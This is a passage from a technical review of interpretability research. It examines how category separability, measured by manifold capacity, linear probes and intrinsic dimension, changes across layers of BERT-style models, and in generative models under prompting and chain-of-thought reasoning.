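Dependency depth is the exception to the contrast between masked and visible positions. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the main word of the sentence. In the example, "poured" is the main word, "milk" has depth one and "the" has depth two. The other four categories depend mostly on the word itself. For example, "milk" is usually a noun wherever it occurs, but its depth may be one in one sentence and five in another. The input vector of a visible word therefore contains little information about depth, which leaves little separability for the context to reduce.

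The capacity estimates use the older correction for correlated centers, which can overestimate capacity when correlations are strong. That error should make both trends look weaker than they are, because the centers were most correlated where capacity was lowest, in the early layers for masked positions and in the late layers for visible words.

### What happens to a visible word's identity

Other methods confirm that a visible word becomes harder to identify in deeper layers, at least up to a point. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers with the same design, data and starting weights: one to fill in masked words, one to predict the next word and one to translate. To estimate how much information a representation contains about its own token, they sorted 5 million representations of common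 tokens into 10,000 clusters and calculated how well each representation's cluster predicted its token.

In the translation network, this information decreased only slightly with depth, presumably because translation depends on the exact word. In the network that predicted the next word, it decreased sharply. In the gap-filling network, it decreased at first but recovered in the top two layers. A second test gave similar results. It checked whether the nearest neighbors of a word's representation came from the same word or from similar ones, such as "are" and "was" for "is".

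The recovery makes sense given how these networks train. In training, 3 percent of the positions in a text show a token but still count toward the score, and half of those tokens are random replacements. Nothing in the input marks these positions, so the top layers have to be able to predict a word at every position. When Voita and colleagues looked only at the randomly replaced tokens, information about the displayed token fell with depth while information about the original token rose. They also plotted the representations at masked positions, which formed a single cluster in the first layer and separated by word in higher layers, as the capacity results would suggest.

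Li and Subramani (2025) found no such recovery in BERT itself. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, they trained linear probes to identify a visible word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. In BERT-base, accuracy fell from 86 percent at the input to 56 percent three-quarters of the way up and 51 percent at the last layer. It fell from 90 to 53 percent in BERT-large and from 91 to 31 percent in the newer DeBERTa-v3-Large. The results may differ because Voita and colleagues used only common words, while most of the probes' errors in Li and Subramani's study involved rare lexemes.

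It is unclear whether the identity of these words is lost at their position or only tangled. Li and Subramani describe it as increasingly entangled. If it were only tangled, a nonlinear probe should be much more accurate than a linear one, but theirs was only slightly more accurate at most depths. However, their nonlinear probe had only 64 hidden units, which is few for so many lexemes.

The same study found that deep layers preserve grammatical form much better than word identity. Linear probes for inflection (such as singular versus plural or past versus present) were 93 to 98 percent accurate at all five depths in BERT-base. It can therefore be easy to tell from a deep layer that a word is a past-tense verb, even when the verb itself is hard to identify.

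### The space that masked positions occupy

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, studied the representations of all masked positions together instead of single categories. Using text with 5 million tokens, they found that the number of directions needed to account for 90 percent of the variance in these representations grew with depth in RoBERTa. They argue that this number must grow because all masks start from the same token vector but must end up predicting many different words.

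Each category's manifold therefore shrinks at masked positions, while the cloud containing all the manifolds spreads out. The same two changes occurred in Deep Speech 2 during training.

Meng and colleagues then passed the same text through RoBERTa without any masks. The representations occupied fewer directions than they had with masks, especially in the deeper layers. RoBERTa thus appears to use some directions only for masks. Meng and colleagues also offer a proof that training on masks must have this effect, though it covers only the attention step of each layer. To fix this, they trained a network whose main part never receives the mask symbol. It used more of its directions for real words and did better on standard language tests.

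These results suggest caution when comparing masked and visible positions. A hyperplane that separates nouns from verbs at masked positions may not separate them at visible positions, because it may rely on directions in which visible words hardly vary.

### Words with more than one part of speech

Capacity at visible words falls overall, but it improves for ambiguous ones. "Play" is a noun in "The play ended early" and a verb in "They play chess". Both occurrences have the same token vector, so almost nothing distinguishes them at the input. When Mamou and colleagues restricted the part-of-speech manifolds to ambiguous words, the manifolds became more separable with depth, most strongly in the middle layers. The word itself does not determine the category in these cases, so the network must infer it from context, much as it does at a mask.

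The number of words that a tag covers matters too. English has only a handful of determiners, such as "the" and "a", so 50 samples of them form a few tight clumps at the input, and context can hardly make these tighter. Fifty samples of nouns may be 50 different words, whose input vectors are scattered over a wide region. Mamou and colleagues found clearer signs of emerging manifolds among tags that cover many words than among tags that cover few.

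Prepositions provide an independent check, because there are few of them and most have several functions. The word "in" marks a time in "I was booked for 2 nights at this hotel in Oct 2007", but a place in other sentences. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes to identify a preposition's function from its representation in BERT-base. Accuracy was 55 percent at the input, rose to 88 percent in layer 8 and fell to 85 percent in layer 12. This matches the pattern for ambiguous words in the capacity measurements, except that the peak comes a little later.

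### Why probe accuracy can rise while capacity falls

The same probe study seems to contradict the fall in capacity at visible words, since its probes for parts of speech, semantic tags and named entities all did better inside BERT than at the input. The table gives scores out of 100 for linear probes on BERT-base:

| Probe | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
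| Part of speech (Liu and colleagues) | 90.0 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| Semantic tag (Liu and colleagues) | 82.3 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Named entity (Liu and colleagues) | 53.5 | 73.8 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 80.6 |
| Inflection (Li and Subramani) | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Lexeme (Li and Subramani) | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |

The first row resolves part of the conflict. The probe already gets 90 percent of the tags right at the input, where it has little information beyond the word itself. GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, also reaches about 90 percent. Context can improve only the remaining tenth, which is mainly ambiguous words and words that were rare or absent in the probe's training data. By layer 6 the errors have dropped from 10 percent to 3 percent. The rise in probe accuracy is therefore largely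 the same improvement that Mamou and colleagues measured for ambiguous words alone.

The size of the training set explains much of the remaining difference between the probe and capacity results. Mamou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on visible words. When they trained on 80 percent of the samples and tested on the other 20 percent, accuracy rose with depth, as in the earlier probe studies. When they trained on only 10 percent and tested on the other 90 percent, accuracy fell with depth, as capacity does. For a tag with 50 samples, the first split would give 40 training examples and the second only five.

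A likely reason is that deeper layers allow a better classifier but require more examples to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe's error in percent is 10 + 2,000/n at the input and 3 + 9,000/n in a middle layer, where n is the number of training examples. The first term is the error that remains with any number of examples, and the second is the extra error from having too few.

| Training examples | Error at the input | Error in the middle layer |
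|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10.2% | 3.9% |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, the input looks like the better representation, and with more than 1,000 the middle layer does. Both rankings are correct for their number of examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes instead to fix a low target loss, or error, and measure how hard it is to learn a probe that reaches it. In this illustration, a probe on the middle layer needs 4,500 examples to reach an error of 5 percent, and a probe on the input cannot reach it.

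The noun and verb uses of each word can separate in the same layer where the two categories mix overall. At the input, every word is a tight clump, and the noun and verb uses of "play" lie almost on top of each other. By a middle layer the clump has spread out, with the noun uses toward one side and the verb uses toward the other, and a probe with plenty of examples can find the direction that separates them. But the clumps of all the other words have also spread out, mostly in directions unrelated to part of speech. The noun manifold is therefore larger and varies in more directions, so separating it takes more dimensions, and the irrevelant variation easily misleads a probe with few examples.

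Probe accuracy and capacity also weight the tags differently. On ordinary text, a probe's accuracy depends mostly on the common tags. The capacity measurement used 50 samples of every tag, so a rare tag with a widely spread manifold counted as much as nouns.

In BERT, parts of speech at visible words become harder to learn from a few examples with depth, whereas objects became easier to learn in the image network that Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky studied. Probe results for a single training-set size are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

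### Separable in the full space

Categories can remain separable in the layer as a whole even when capacity falls. *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tests for separability without training a probe. It starts with every sample as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups that share a label. It rejects a merge if the convex hull of the new group would overlap with a group with a different label. If each label ends up as a single group, a hyperplane can separate any two of the labels.

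With 17 part-of-speech labels, the procedure ended with 17 groups for BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. This test was much easier than separating random dichotomies in as few dimensions as possible, because it used all the units of a representation and compared labels only in pairs. A layer could therefore lose a lot of capacity and still pass.

RoBERTa-large ended with 1,487 groups, so Zhou and Srikumar concluded that its best classifier is not linear. But the labels are probably less tangled than this number suggests, because a linear classifier on RoBERTa-large still fitted 99.97 percent of the training samples. The procedure tolerates no overlap, so a few stray words can block many merges, and manifold capacity has the same weakness.

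### Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tags

Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned from unlabeled text and trains it further on labeled examples of one task. When Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, the capacity of the part-of-speech manifolds rose from 0.09 to 0.24, and the F1 score for tagging rose from 0.04 to 0.87. Each tag needed about 11 dimensions before fine-tuning and about 4 afterward. If the manifold radius stayed at 1, this gain would come from a drop in manifold dimension from about 22 to about 8, according to the theory's simplified formula.

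At the start, the network could hardly tag anything (an F1 score of 0.04), but its capacity was already more than twice the 0.04 expected of structureless data with 50 samples per tag. Tagging requires a new output layer, which starts with random weights and so performs poorly even if the layers below it separate the categories well. Much of the early rise in F1 must therefore come from training the output layer. Capacity does not depend on any particular output layer, so its increase shows that the representations changed as well.

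The result also helps explain why capacity falls at visible words before fine-tuning. In the original task, the model rarely has to predict a visible word, and never its part of speech. When the model is fine-tuned to tag each visible word, the tags become more separable. Speech networks changed similarly when their training task switched from recognizing words to recognizing speakers.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), a later study by Zhou and Srikumar, used their clustering procedure to follow part-of-speech tags through fine-tuning. In the last layer of BERT-base, the centers of the three closest tags moved away from each other. Across their tasks, the distance from a label to its nearest neighbor tended to grow, although for some labels it shrank temporarily. They conclude that wider gaps leave room for more classifiers that fit the training labels, which should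 help with new examples. However, wider gaps raise capacity less if the manifolds also grow.

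## How do prompts and step-by-step reasoning change separability in generative language models?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, but a generative language model can also switch tasks when only its prompt, the text it receives, changes. The prompt can make categories more separable without any training. Worked examples in the prompt increase separability more than instructions do, but greater separability does not always improve the model's answers. When a model reasons step by step, each intermediate result becomes separable as the model computes it, then less separable, and then more separable again when a later step uses it.

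### Instructions and worked examples

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, measured manifold capacity in two base models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Gemma 2 2B (26 layers), which were trained only to predict the next token. The experiment needed sentences that belong to several categories at once, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them. Each sentence has one of five sentiments (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), one of five topics and one of five intents, such as literal or sarcastic. For example, "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle" expresses fear, concerns health and is meant literally. The test set had 500 sentences, 100 for each category.

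Kirsanov and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The raw prompt contained only the sentence and the word "Category". The instruction prompt also described the task and listed the five possible answers. The demonstration prompt had no instruction, but included 1 to 40 other labeled sentences before the test sentence. In some versions, letters replaced the labels, or the labels were consistently swapped, so every joyful example might be labeled "Anger".

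They also measured two representations, the average over all the tokens of the test sentence and the representation of the prompt's last token. A generative model processes text from left to right, so each token's representation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The average reflects what the model extracts as it processes the sentence. The model predicts its answer from the last token, so everything relevant to the answer has to reach that position by the final layer.

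In the sentence averages, worked examples raised the capacity for sentiment in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of Llama. The instruction had much less effect. Examples with correct labels, letters or swapped labels gave similar results, so the gain must come mainly from seeing similar sentences. The middle layers also matter for identifying the task. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that representations of the task shown by a prompt's examples concentrate in a band of middle layers across 12 pretrained models.

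At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from as early as layer 8 through the final layers. Worked examples raised it further. In both cases the manifolds varied in fewer directions, and their positions relative to each other changed in a way that favored separation. Kirsanov and colleagues measured dimension with the participation ratio instead of anchor points, so their dimension values are not comparable with those for AlexNet. Their dichotomies also separate one category from the other four, instead of assigning each category to a side at random.

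### When the readout does not match the representation

Higher capacity did not always come with more accurate answers. A couple of worked examples were enough to give Llama's last token a higher capacity than the instruction did, but with five or fewer examples Llama still classified sentiment less accurately than with the instruction.

The likely explanation is a mismatch between the representations and the model's readout. The readout is the output layer, which has one fixed weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. It computes the dot product of the last token's representation with each vector and gives the highest probability to the token with the largest result. Whether "Joy" scores above "Fear" therefore depends only on the dot product of the representation with the difference between their vectors.

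Suppose two joyful sentences have the representations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two fearful ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). If the "Joy" vector minus the "Fear" vector is (1, 0), both joyful sentences score 2 and both fearful ones score −2, so all four answers are right. If the difference is (0, 1), the scores are 1 and −1 in each group, so half the answers are wrong. Capacity is the same in both cases because it depends only on the four points.

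This mismatch was clearest when Kirsanov and colleagues kept the number of examples at five and varied which examples they used. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but the capacity of the last token in the final layer barely changed. The capacity profiles across layers were nearly identical in the five best and five worst runs, and even the worst runs had higher capacity than the instruction prompt.

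Part of this mismatch may arise because the model sometimes doesn't name a sentiment at all. A model that always answered "Joy" would be right 20 percent of the time, so an accuracy below 10 percent is worse than guessing. Kirsanov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was not the start of the correct label. A model that distinguished the sentiments perfectly would therefore score zero if it always gave other words a higher probability than the labels.

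Swapped labels also produced low accuracy, although capacity stayed close to its value with correct labels. The sentiments were still separable in the model's representations, but the model could not learn to output "Anger" for joy. Capacity at the last token was much lower when the labels were letters, so the readout cannot be the only reason the model needed more examples in that case.

An earlier study, *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024), tested the mismatch by replacing the readout. It averaged the final-layer representations of 16 labeled prompts per category to get a center for each category, then gave each new prompt the label of the nearest center. Across six models and ten sets of texts, this classifier beat methods based on the probabilities of the label words by about 20 to 50 percent, although those methods could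 use the same labeled prompts. The final layer therefore contains linearly readable category information that the model does not use in its answers.

The gap between representation and readout changes from layer to layer. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) measures separability in seven models with up to 70 billion parameters by the accuracy of a linear probe. It also measures alignment, which is how well the direction separating two labels matches the difference between their output vectors. For a choice between two labels, the paper proves that the model's accuracy can't exceed that of the best linear boundary. The model reaches that limit if the two directions match and no other token outscores both labels.

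When Llama 2 70B had eight examples in its prompt, separability rose in the early layers and then leveled off, while alignment rose in the middle and late layers. Without examples, separability was almost as high, but alignment stayed low and the model rarely produced the right label. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) found the same sequence in three sets of texts: separability peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment improved only in the final ones.

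Yang and colleagues also switched off selected attention heads, the parallel units that determine which earlier tokens a position takes information from. Switching off heads that attend to the immediately preceding token mainly reduced separability, while switching off heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples mainly reduced alignment.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
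| None | 81% | |
| Random heads | 79% | negligible |
| Heads that look at the preceding token | 33% | lower separability |
| Heads that look at earlier labels | 2.5% | lower alignment |

Yang and colleagues conclude that worked examples improve accuracy mostly through alignment and have little effect on separability. Kirsanov and colleagues, however, found a clear rise in capacity. The two results may be compatible, because capacity can rise even when a probe is already accurate and has little room to improve.

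A readout can also lag behind the representations during training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models saved at different points in training. After 512 steps, a linear probe on the final representations of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model itself still chose between singular and plural verb forms at chance. The lag mostly disappeared later in training, so it cannot by itself explain the mismatch in a fully trained model such as Llama 3.1.

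### Prompting for one task and measuring another

Because every sentence had three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model for one task and measure how separable the categories of another task were. For instance, they could prompt it with sentences labeled by sentiment and group the test sentences into manifolds by topic.

In the sentence averages, examples of one task also raised capacity for the other tasks, though by a smaller amount. This fits the finding that the labels hardly matter at this stage. More sentences of the same kind seem to help the model extract several of their properties, including ones the task in the prompt doesn't require.

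At the last token, examples of another task also raised capacity in the earlier layers, but in the later layers each additional example lowered it. A prompt with many sentiment examples therefore made topics harder to separate just before the model answered. Capacity for the prompted task, however, rose from about layer 12 and stayed high through the last layer.

Speech networks showed a similar trade-off when training on words made speakers harder to separate, but Llama's weights did not change. The speaker manifolds in the speech networks also gained dimensions, whereas the dimension of Llama's manifolds fell for both prompted and unprompted tasks. The tasks differed instead in how the manifolds' centers lined up with the directions in which the manifolds varied.

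Kirsanov and colleagues also tested prompt tuning, which puts a few trainable vectors before the sentence and adjusts them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors need not correspond to words. They produced more accurate answers than worked examples, yet the last token's capacity ended between its values with the instruction and with worked examples. The sentence averages showed no peak around layer 12, and the gain at the last token came later in the network than with ordinary prompts. Capacity for unprompted tasks dropped more than with worked examples.

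The most accurate method therefore did not produce the most separable categories, which is further evidence that accuracy depends heavily on the readout. Prompt tuning optimizes the model's answers, so it can improve the match between the model's representations and its output layer even where capacity hardly changes.

The main single-task results also held for two established datasets, one of news articles and one of questions, so they do not depend on sentences written by Claude. All these tasks end with a single label, and Kirsanov and colleagues suggested studying longer outputs next, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

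### Reasoning through a tree of true and false statements

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) applied manifold capacity to step-by-step reasoning. The main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". An "xor" is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. Each expression forms a tree. Each of the lowest nodes combines two given values, and each higher node combines the results of the two nodes below it, called its children. The largest trees had five levels and 31 nodes. There were 256 expressions, half of them true.

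Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solved the nodes in a fixed order, and for each node it wrote a header, a line with the logic and a line with the result. It got the final answer right for 254 of the 256 expressions (99 percent), compared with 59 percent when it had to answer immediately, so it needed to write out the steps to perform well on this task.

In the second task, Ministral read a short description of an applicant and decided whether that person met a set of criteria. It had to find facts such as age, income and credit score, compare each one with a threshold, and combine the results with "and" or "or" in a small tree. This task also had 256 items, and the model got all of them right, including every intermediate result.

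Because the format was fixed, Chun, Polo and Chung could compare the same moment across all items. For example, they took the representation of the last token before the model wrote a node's result, which gave one point for each of the 256 expressions, and divided these points into two categories by whether a chosen node was true or false. With two categories, capacity is 2/N*, where N* is the number of dimensions needed to separate them. For 256 structureless points, N* would be about 128 and capacity about 0.016.

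The same 256 points can be divided by the value of any node in the tree, including nodes the model is not working on, so each node has its own capacity at every moment of the reasoning.

### The path of a single node

In a tree with four levels, nodes 5 and 6 are the children of node 11. Suppose node 5 is "True xor True", which is false, and node 6 is "False or True", which is true. Node 11 is "node 5 and node 6", so it is false. The model solves nodes 7 to 10 in between. At layer 20 of Ministral, the typical course of node 5's separability is as follows:

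| What the model is writing | Capacity for node 5 | Accuracy of a linear probe for node 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Header and logic line of node 5 | rises | rises |
| Token just before the result of node 5 | first peak | peak |
| Nodes 6 and 7 | drops quickly to near the structureless level | stays above 90% |
| Nodes 8 to 10 | low | declines |
| Node 11 | second, lower peak | second peak |

While the model works on node 11, its representations are separable by the values of nodes 5, 6 and 11. The same pattern then repeats for node 11, as the representations become hard to separate by node 11's value after the model has written that result, and easier again when the model reaches the node above it.

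The first peak comes before the model writes the result, so it is not simply an effect of reading the word "True" or "False" in its own text. The same two peaks appeared in the eligibility task, including when the model could explain its decisions in ordinary sentences, with only a short label at the start of each line.

The peaks develop differently across layers. Capacity began to rise in layers 13 to 15 while the model wrote the header and the logic line, and it had risen in every layer by the token before the result. After the model moved past the result, the early layers kept some of this separability as part of the recent context, but the middle layers suppressed it, and the old result was no longer easy to separate in layers 16 to 32. The layer with the highest separability therefore depends on how far the reasoning has progressed. A single profile across layers, like those for image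 networks, would not show this.

The drop in capacity means that the tokens of node 7, for example, no longer separate expressions well by the value of node 5. The model can still retrieve that value from earlier tokens, because a transformer computes a new set of representations for every token it writes and the earlier ones remain available to attention. Consistent with this, child nodes that received more attention while the model solved their parent also had a higher capacity at that moment, with a correlation of 0.72.

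For most nodes, the direction separating true from false at the first peak was nearly perpendicular to the one at the second. But when the model combined two children, the left child's value lay along one direction and the right child's along another, and each direction stayed nearly the same wherever the pair was in the tree. Chun, Polo and Chung infer that the model applies one local rule throughout the tree. This is plausible, since the same two readouts could then retrieve the inputs for every node.

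### Leaving the intermediate values unwritten

The second peak in separability might occur only because the model is about to write the values of nodes 5 and 6 again, as it normally does in the logic line when it solves node 11. Chun, Polo and Chung therefore told the model not to repeat the values. In a stricter version, it had to fill the whole logic line with asterisks. They hid the logic lines of the combined criteria in the eligibility task in the same way.

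The second peak remained in every version, so preparing to write the children's values cannot be its only cause. The experiment changed the text, not the separability, so it does not establish Chun, Polo and Chung's stronger conclusion that the separability of the children is necessary for computing the parent. The model had also already written each child's value once, at that child's own step, so attention could still copy it from there.

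In the version with asterisks, nodes near the top of the tree had lower capacities, and the model got them wrong more often. Capacity and accuracy were positively correlated, partly because of how the categories are defined. They are based on the correct values rather than the model's answers, so a node that the model gets wrong lowers capacity much as a mislabeled photograph does.

### Information retained and information ready for use

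Chun, Polo and Chung explain the difference between the probe and capacity results by distinguishing information that is retained from information that is ready for use. Information is retained if a trained probe can still find it. It is ready for use if the representations are organized so that the two categories separate easily, which high capacity indicates. On this account, node 5's value is both retained and ready when the model computes it, only retained while the model solves the next two nodes, and ready again at node 11.

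A probe can stay perfectly accurate while capacity falls sharply. Suppose, for example, that each representation has eleven coordinates. The first is +a if a node is true and −a if it is false, and the other ten vary for unrelated reasons. A readout that uses only the first coordinate is always right, however small a is. If a is much larger than the variation in the other coordinates, almost any random projection onto one dimension keeps the two categories apart, so capacity is at least 2. If a is much smaller than that variation, separating the categories takes nearly all eleven dimensions, and capacity falls to about 0.2.

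In this example, readiness depends on how large a signal is relative to everything else that varies. Capacity could therefore fall as soon as the model starts the next node because the new calculation adds variation. Chun, Polo and Chung instead suggest that the model rotates old results out of the directions it uses for computation, which would keep them from interfering with the current step. The change of direction between the two peaks supports this idea but does not rule out the simpler explanation.

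It is also uncertain whether the network needs readiness in this sense. Capacity is based on random projections, but a trained network's attention heads and later layers have learned specific directions, as a probe does, so they might also be able to use a weak signal. Strong signals are probably more reliable when many other things vary, but only interventions on the representations can show whether the model depends on strong signals.

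One such intervention gives partial support. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single late-layer representations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17 percent of these representations led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most points in a chain of reasoning therefore do not contain the solution in a form the model can use immediately. The study did not measure whether capacity is higher at the points that do.

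Chun, Polo and Chung propose that the model makes only a few results separable at a time to save space in its representations. They call this dynamic manifold management. Their evidence is that the dimension of the data cloud stayed around 10 throughout the reasoning. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) similarly found that the paths of representations during reasoning collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds in several models.

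However, a shortage of space seems an unlikely explanation in this task. Keeping all 31 nodes of the largest tree separable would take about 31 directions, and models of this size have thousands. Avoiding interference between old and new results is a more convincing explanation. The low dimension may also result partly from the experiment itself, because all the texts have the same format and often the same token at each measured moment, so little besides the truth values can vary.

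### Other models and freer reasoning

The two peaks in the logic task also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which got 97 percent of the final answers right, and in gpt-oss-20b, which got 78 percent. Chun, Polo and Chung treat the gpt-oss-20b result as only a qualitative replication, because the model solved every node correctly in only 170 of the 256 expressions. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the pattern in the free-text version of the eligibility task, where it got 65 percent of the final answers right.

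They name three limits of their work. The models are small or medium-sized, so the pattern may differ in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Both tasks have a fixed tree, unlike competition mathematics or programming. Capacity measures only linear separability, but a model may also use nonlinear computations. A further limit is that the evidence is correlational, since no experiment raised or lowered a node's capacity to see whether the answer changed.

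Evidence from a much larger model supports the first peak. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as it solved small systems of equations. The study passed representations from different layers through the model's output layer to see which number each one made most likely. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it. This method does not measure capacity, and the result does not cover the later fall and second rise.

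In freer mathematical reasoning, researchers have so far measured the separability of solution stages rather than intermediate values. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and trained linear probes on the token before each new step. The probe for step 5 had an accuracy between 0.58 and 0.77 at the lowest layer and exceeded 0.90 only after layer 6. The probe for step 1 was almost perfect at every layer, probably because that step follows the prompt rather than an earlier step.

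Sun and colleagues also found that correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first and diverged toward the end. Using only representations from before the final answer, they scored how likely each solution was to be correct. With features from the last steps, a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one up to 87 percent of the time. With features from the first two steps, the average was 63 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

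Probes like these can pick up superficial differences between texts. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). Accuracy rose with depth from near chance to 100 percent at layer 32, and the three categories formed clearly separate clusters. But differences in task format entirely explained the separation.

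The logic-tree experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than the experiment with numbered steps, because all 256 logic expressions have the same format. When Sun and colleagues applied their probes to solutions without a prescribed format, the best accuracies were still between 0.83 and 0.93, so the wording of the step markers is unlikely to explain their results. But later steps come later in the text in either format, so the probes may partly detect position. The same caution applies to *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which found that different kinds of reasoning operation are more separable than randomly labeled ones in several models, whichever token of the passage represents the operation.

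*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses "untangling" for a different property, the flatness of a model's reasoning paths. It divides the paths' overall dimension by their local dimension, and a ratio near 1 indicates a flat, unfolded shape. For legal reasoning, the ratio was 9.8 in a model with 8 billion parameters and about 1 in a model with 70 billion. As with the smooth paths in speech networks, this ratio does not show whether any categories are easier to separate.

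## Do other measures of the layers agree?

Several groups have studied the layers of trained networks with measures that do not involve anchor points or random dichotomies. Their results mostly agree with the capacity studies that trained networks separate categories with depth, but they disagree about which layers contribute most to the separation. Much of this disagreement arises because the measures respond to the same change at different stages. The rest reflects real differences between networks, which depend on task difficulty and training.

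### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

TwoNN is a common method for estimating the intrinsic dimension of the whole data cloud, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. It uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors. In a cloud with d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first is 1/2^d. That chance is one in two on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The estimate is therefore high if the two distances are usually similar.

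In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found a "hunchback" profile in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, in which the intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers. It ended between 13 and 24 in a broad range of these networks. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a similar early peak in two families of self-supervised transformers, each in three sizes:

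| Model | Peak | After the peak | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT (images) | 25, 28 and 32 | about 22 | second, lower peak in the two larger models |
| ESM-2 (proteins) | 20, 25 and 32 | 5 to 7 | rises again toward the value at the input |

The dimension rises in the late layers of ESM-2 because the model is trained to restore missing parts of a protein sequence. An image classifier has no such task, so its dimension can keep falling until the output.

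Generative language models also have a peak. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) passed 20-token texts through five 32-layer models and examined the last token. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak grew during training and shrank sharply when the words were shuffled, so it depends on what the models have learned about language.

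Even at its peak, the dimension was in the tens, though the layers had 4,096 units. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) similarly estimated that representations in six smaller language models occupy only 1 to 3 percent of the available dimensions.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) warns that a rise in estimated dimension near the input can be an artifact of the estimate. Suppose the data form a flat sheet a thousand times longer than it is wide. With limited samples, each point's nearest neighbors lie along the length of the sheet, and the estimator returns 1 instead of 2. If a layer widens the sheet, the estimate rises to 2, although the data always had two dimensions. In the study's convolutional networks, trained on artificial data, the dimension only fell with depth. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that their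 estimates were stable when they used more distant neighbors.

### Meaning is readable from the peak onward

Valeriani and colleagues located the best layer for categories without training a probe. For each image in iGPT, they calculated the share of its 30 nearest neighbors that had the same label. This share was highest near the low point after the first peak, about 40 percent of the way through the network. The share of neighbors from the same protein family was also high in the long low stretch of ESM-2. The researchers propose using this low point to choose a layer when no labels are available.

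Cheng and colleagues place the crucial step earlier, at the peak. Probes for grammar and meaning improved from poor to fair around the peak, as did linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. Both this result and the earlier one could be true if information first becomes readable at the peak and is easiest to read after it, though Cheng and colleagues present the two as contradictory.

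Differences between the methods would also produce this order. A probe needs only one direction that distinguishes the categories, while nearest neighbors share a label only if the category affects distances more than all other variation does. Layers that remove unrelated variation after the peak could therefore make neighbors more likely to share a label, long after the layer where a probe first separates the categories.

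Both results suggest looking for categories in the middle of a self-supervised model rather than at its end. *Layer by Layer* (2025), a study of language models by Skean and colleagues, similarly found that intermediate layers often provide better features for other tasks than the last layer does.

### The whole cloud and its categories

A rise in the dimension of the whole cloud does not imply that the categories are becoming more tangled. Suppose there are ten categories. In an early layer, their centers lie along one line, and every category varies in the same four other directions. In a later layer, the centers differ in nine directions, and every category varies in only one more. If the variance is the same in each direction, the dimensions are:

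| | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in which each category varies | 4 | 1 |
| Directions in which the centers differ | 1 | 9 |
| Dimension of the whole cloud | 5 | 10 |

Each category's dimension falls from 4 to 1, while the dimension of the whole cloud doubles. The same pattern occurred in Deep Speech 2 during training and at masked positions in text models.

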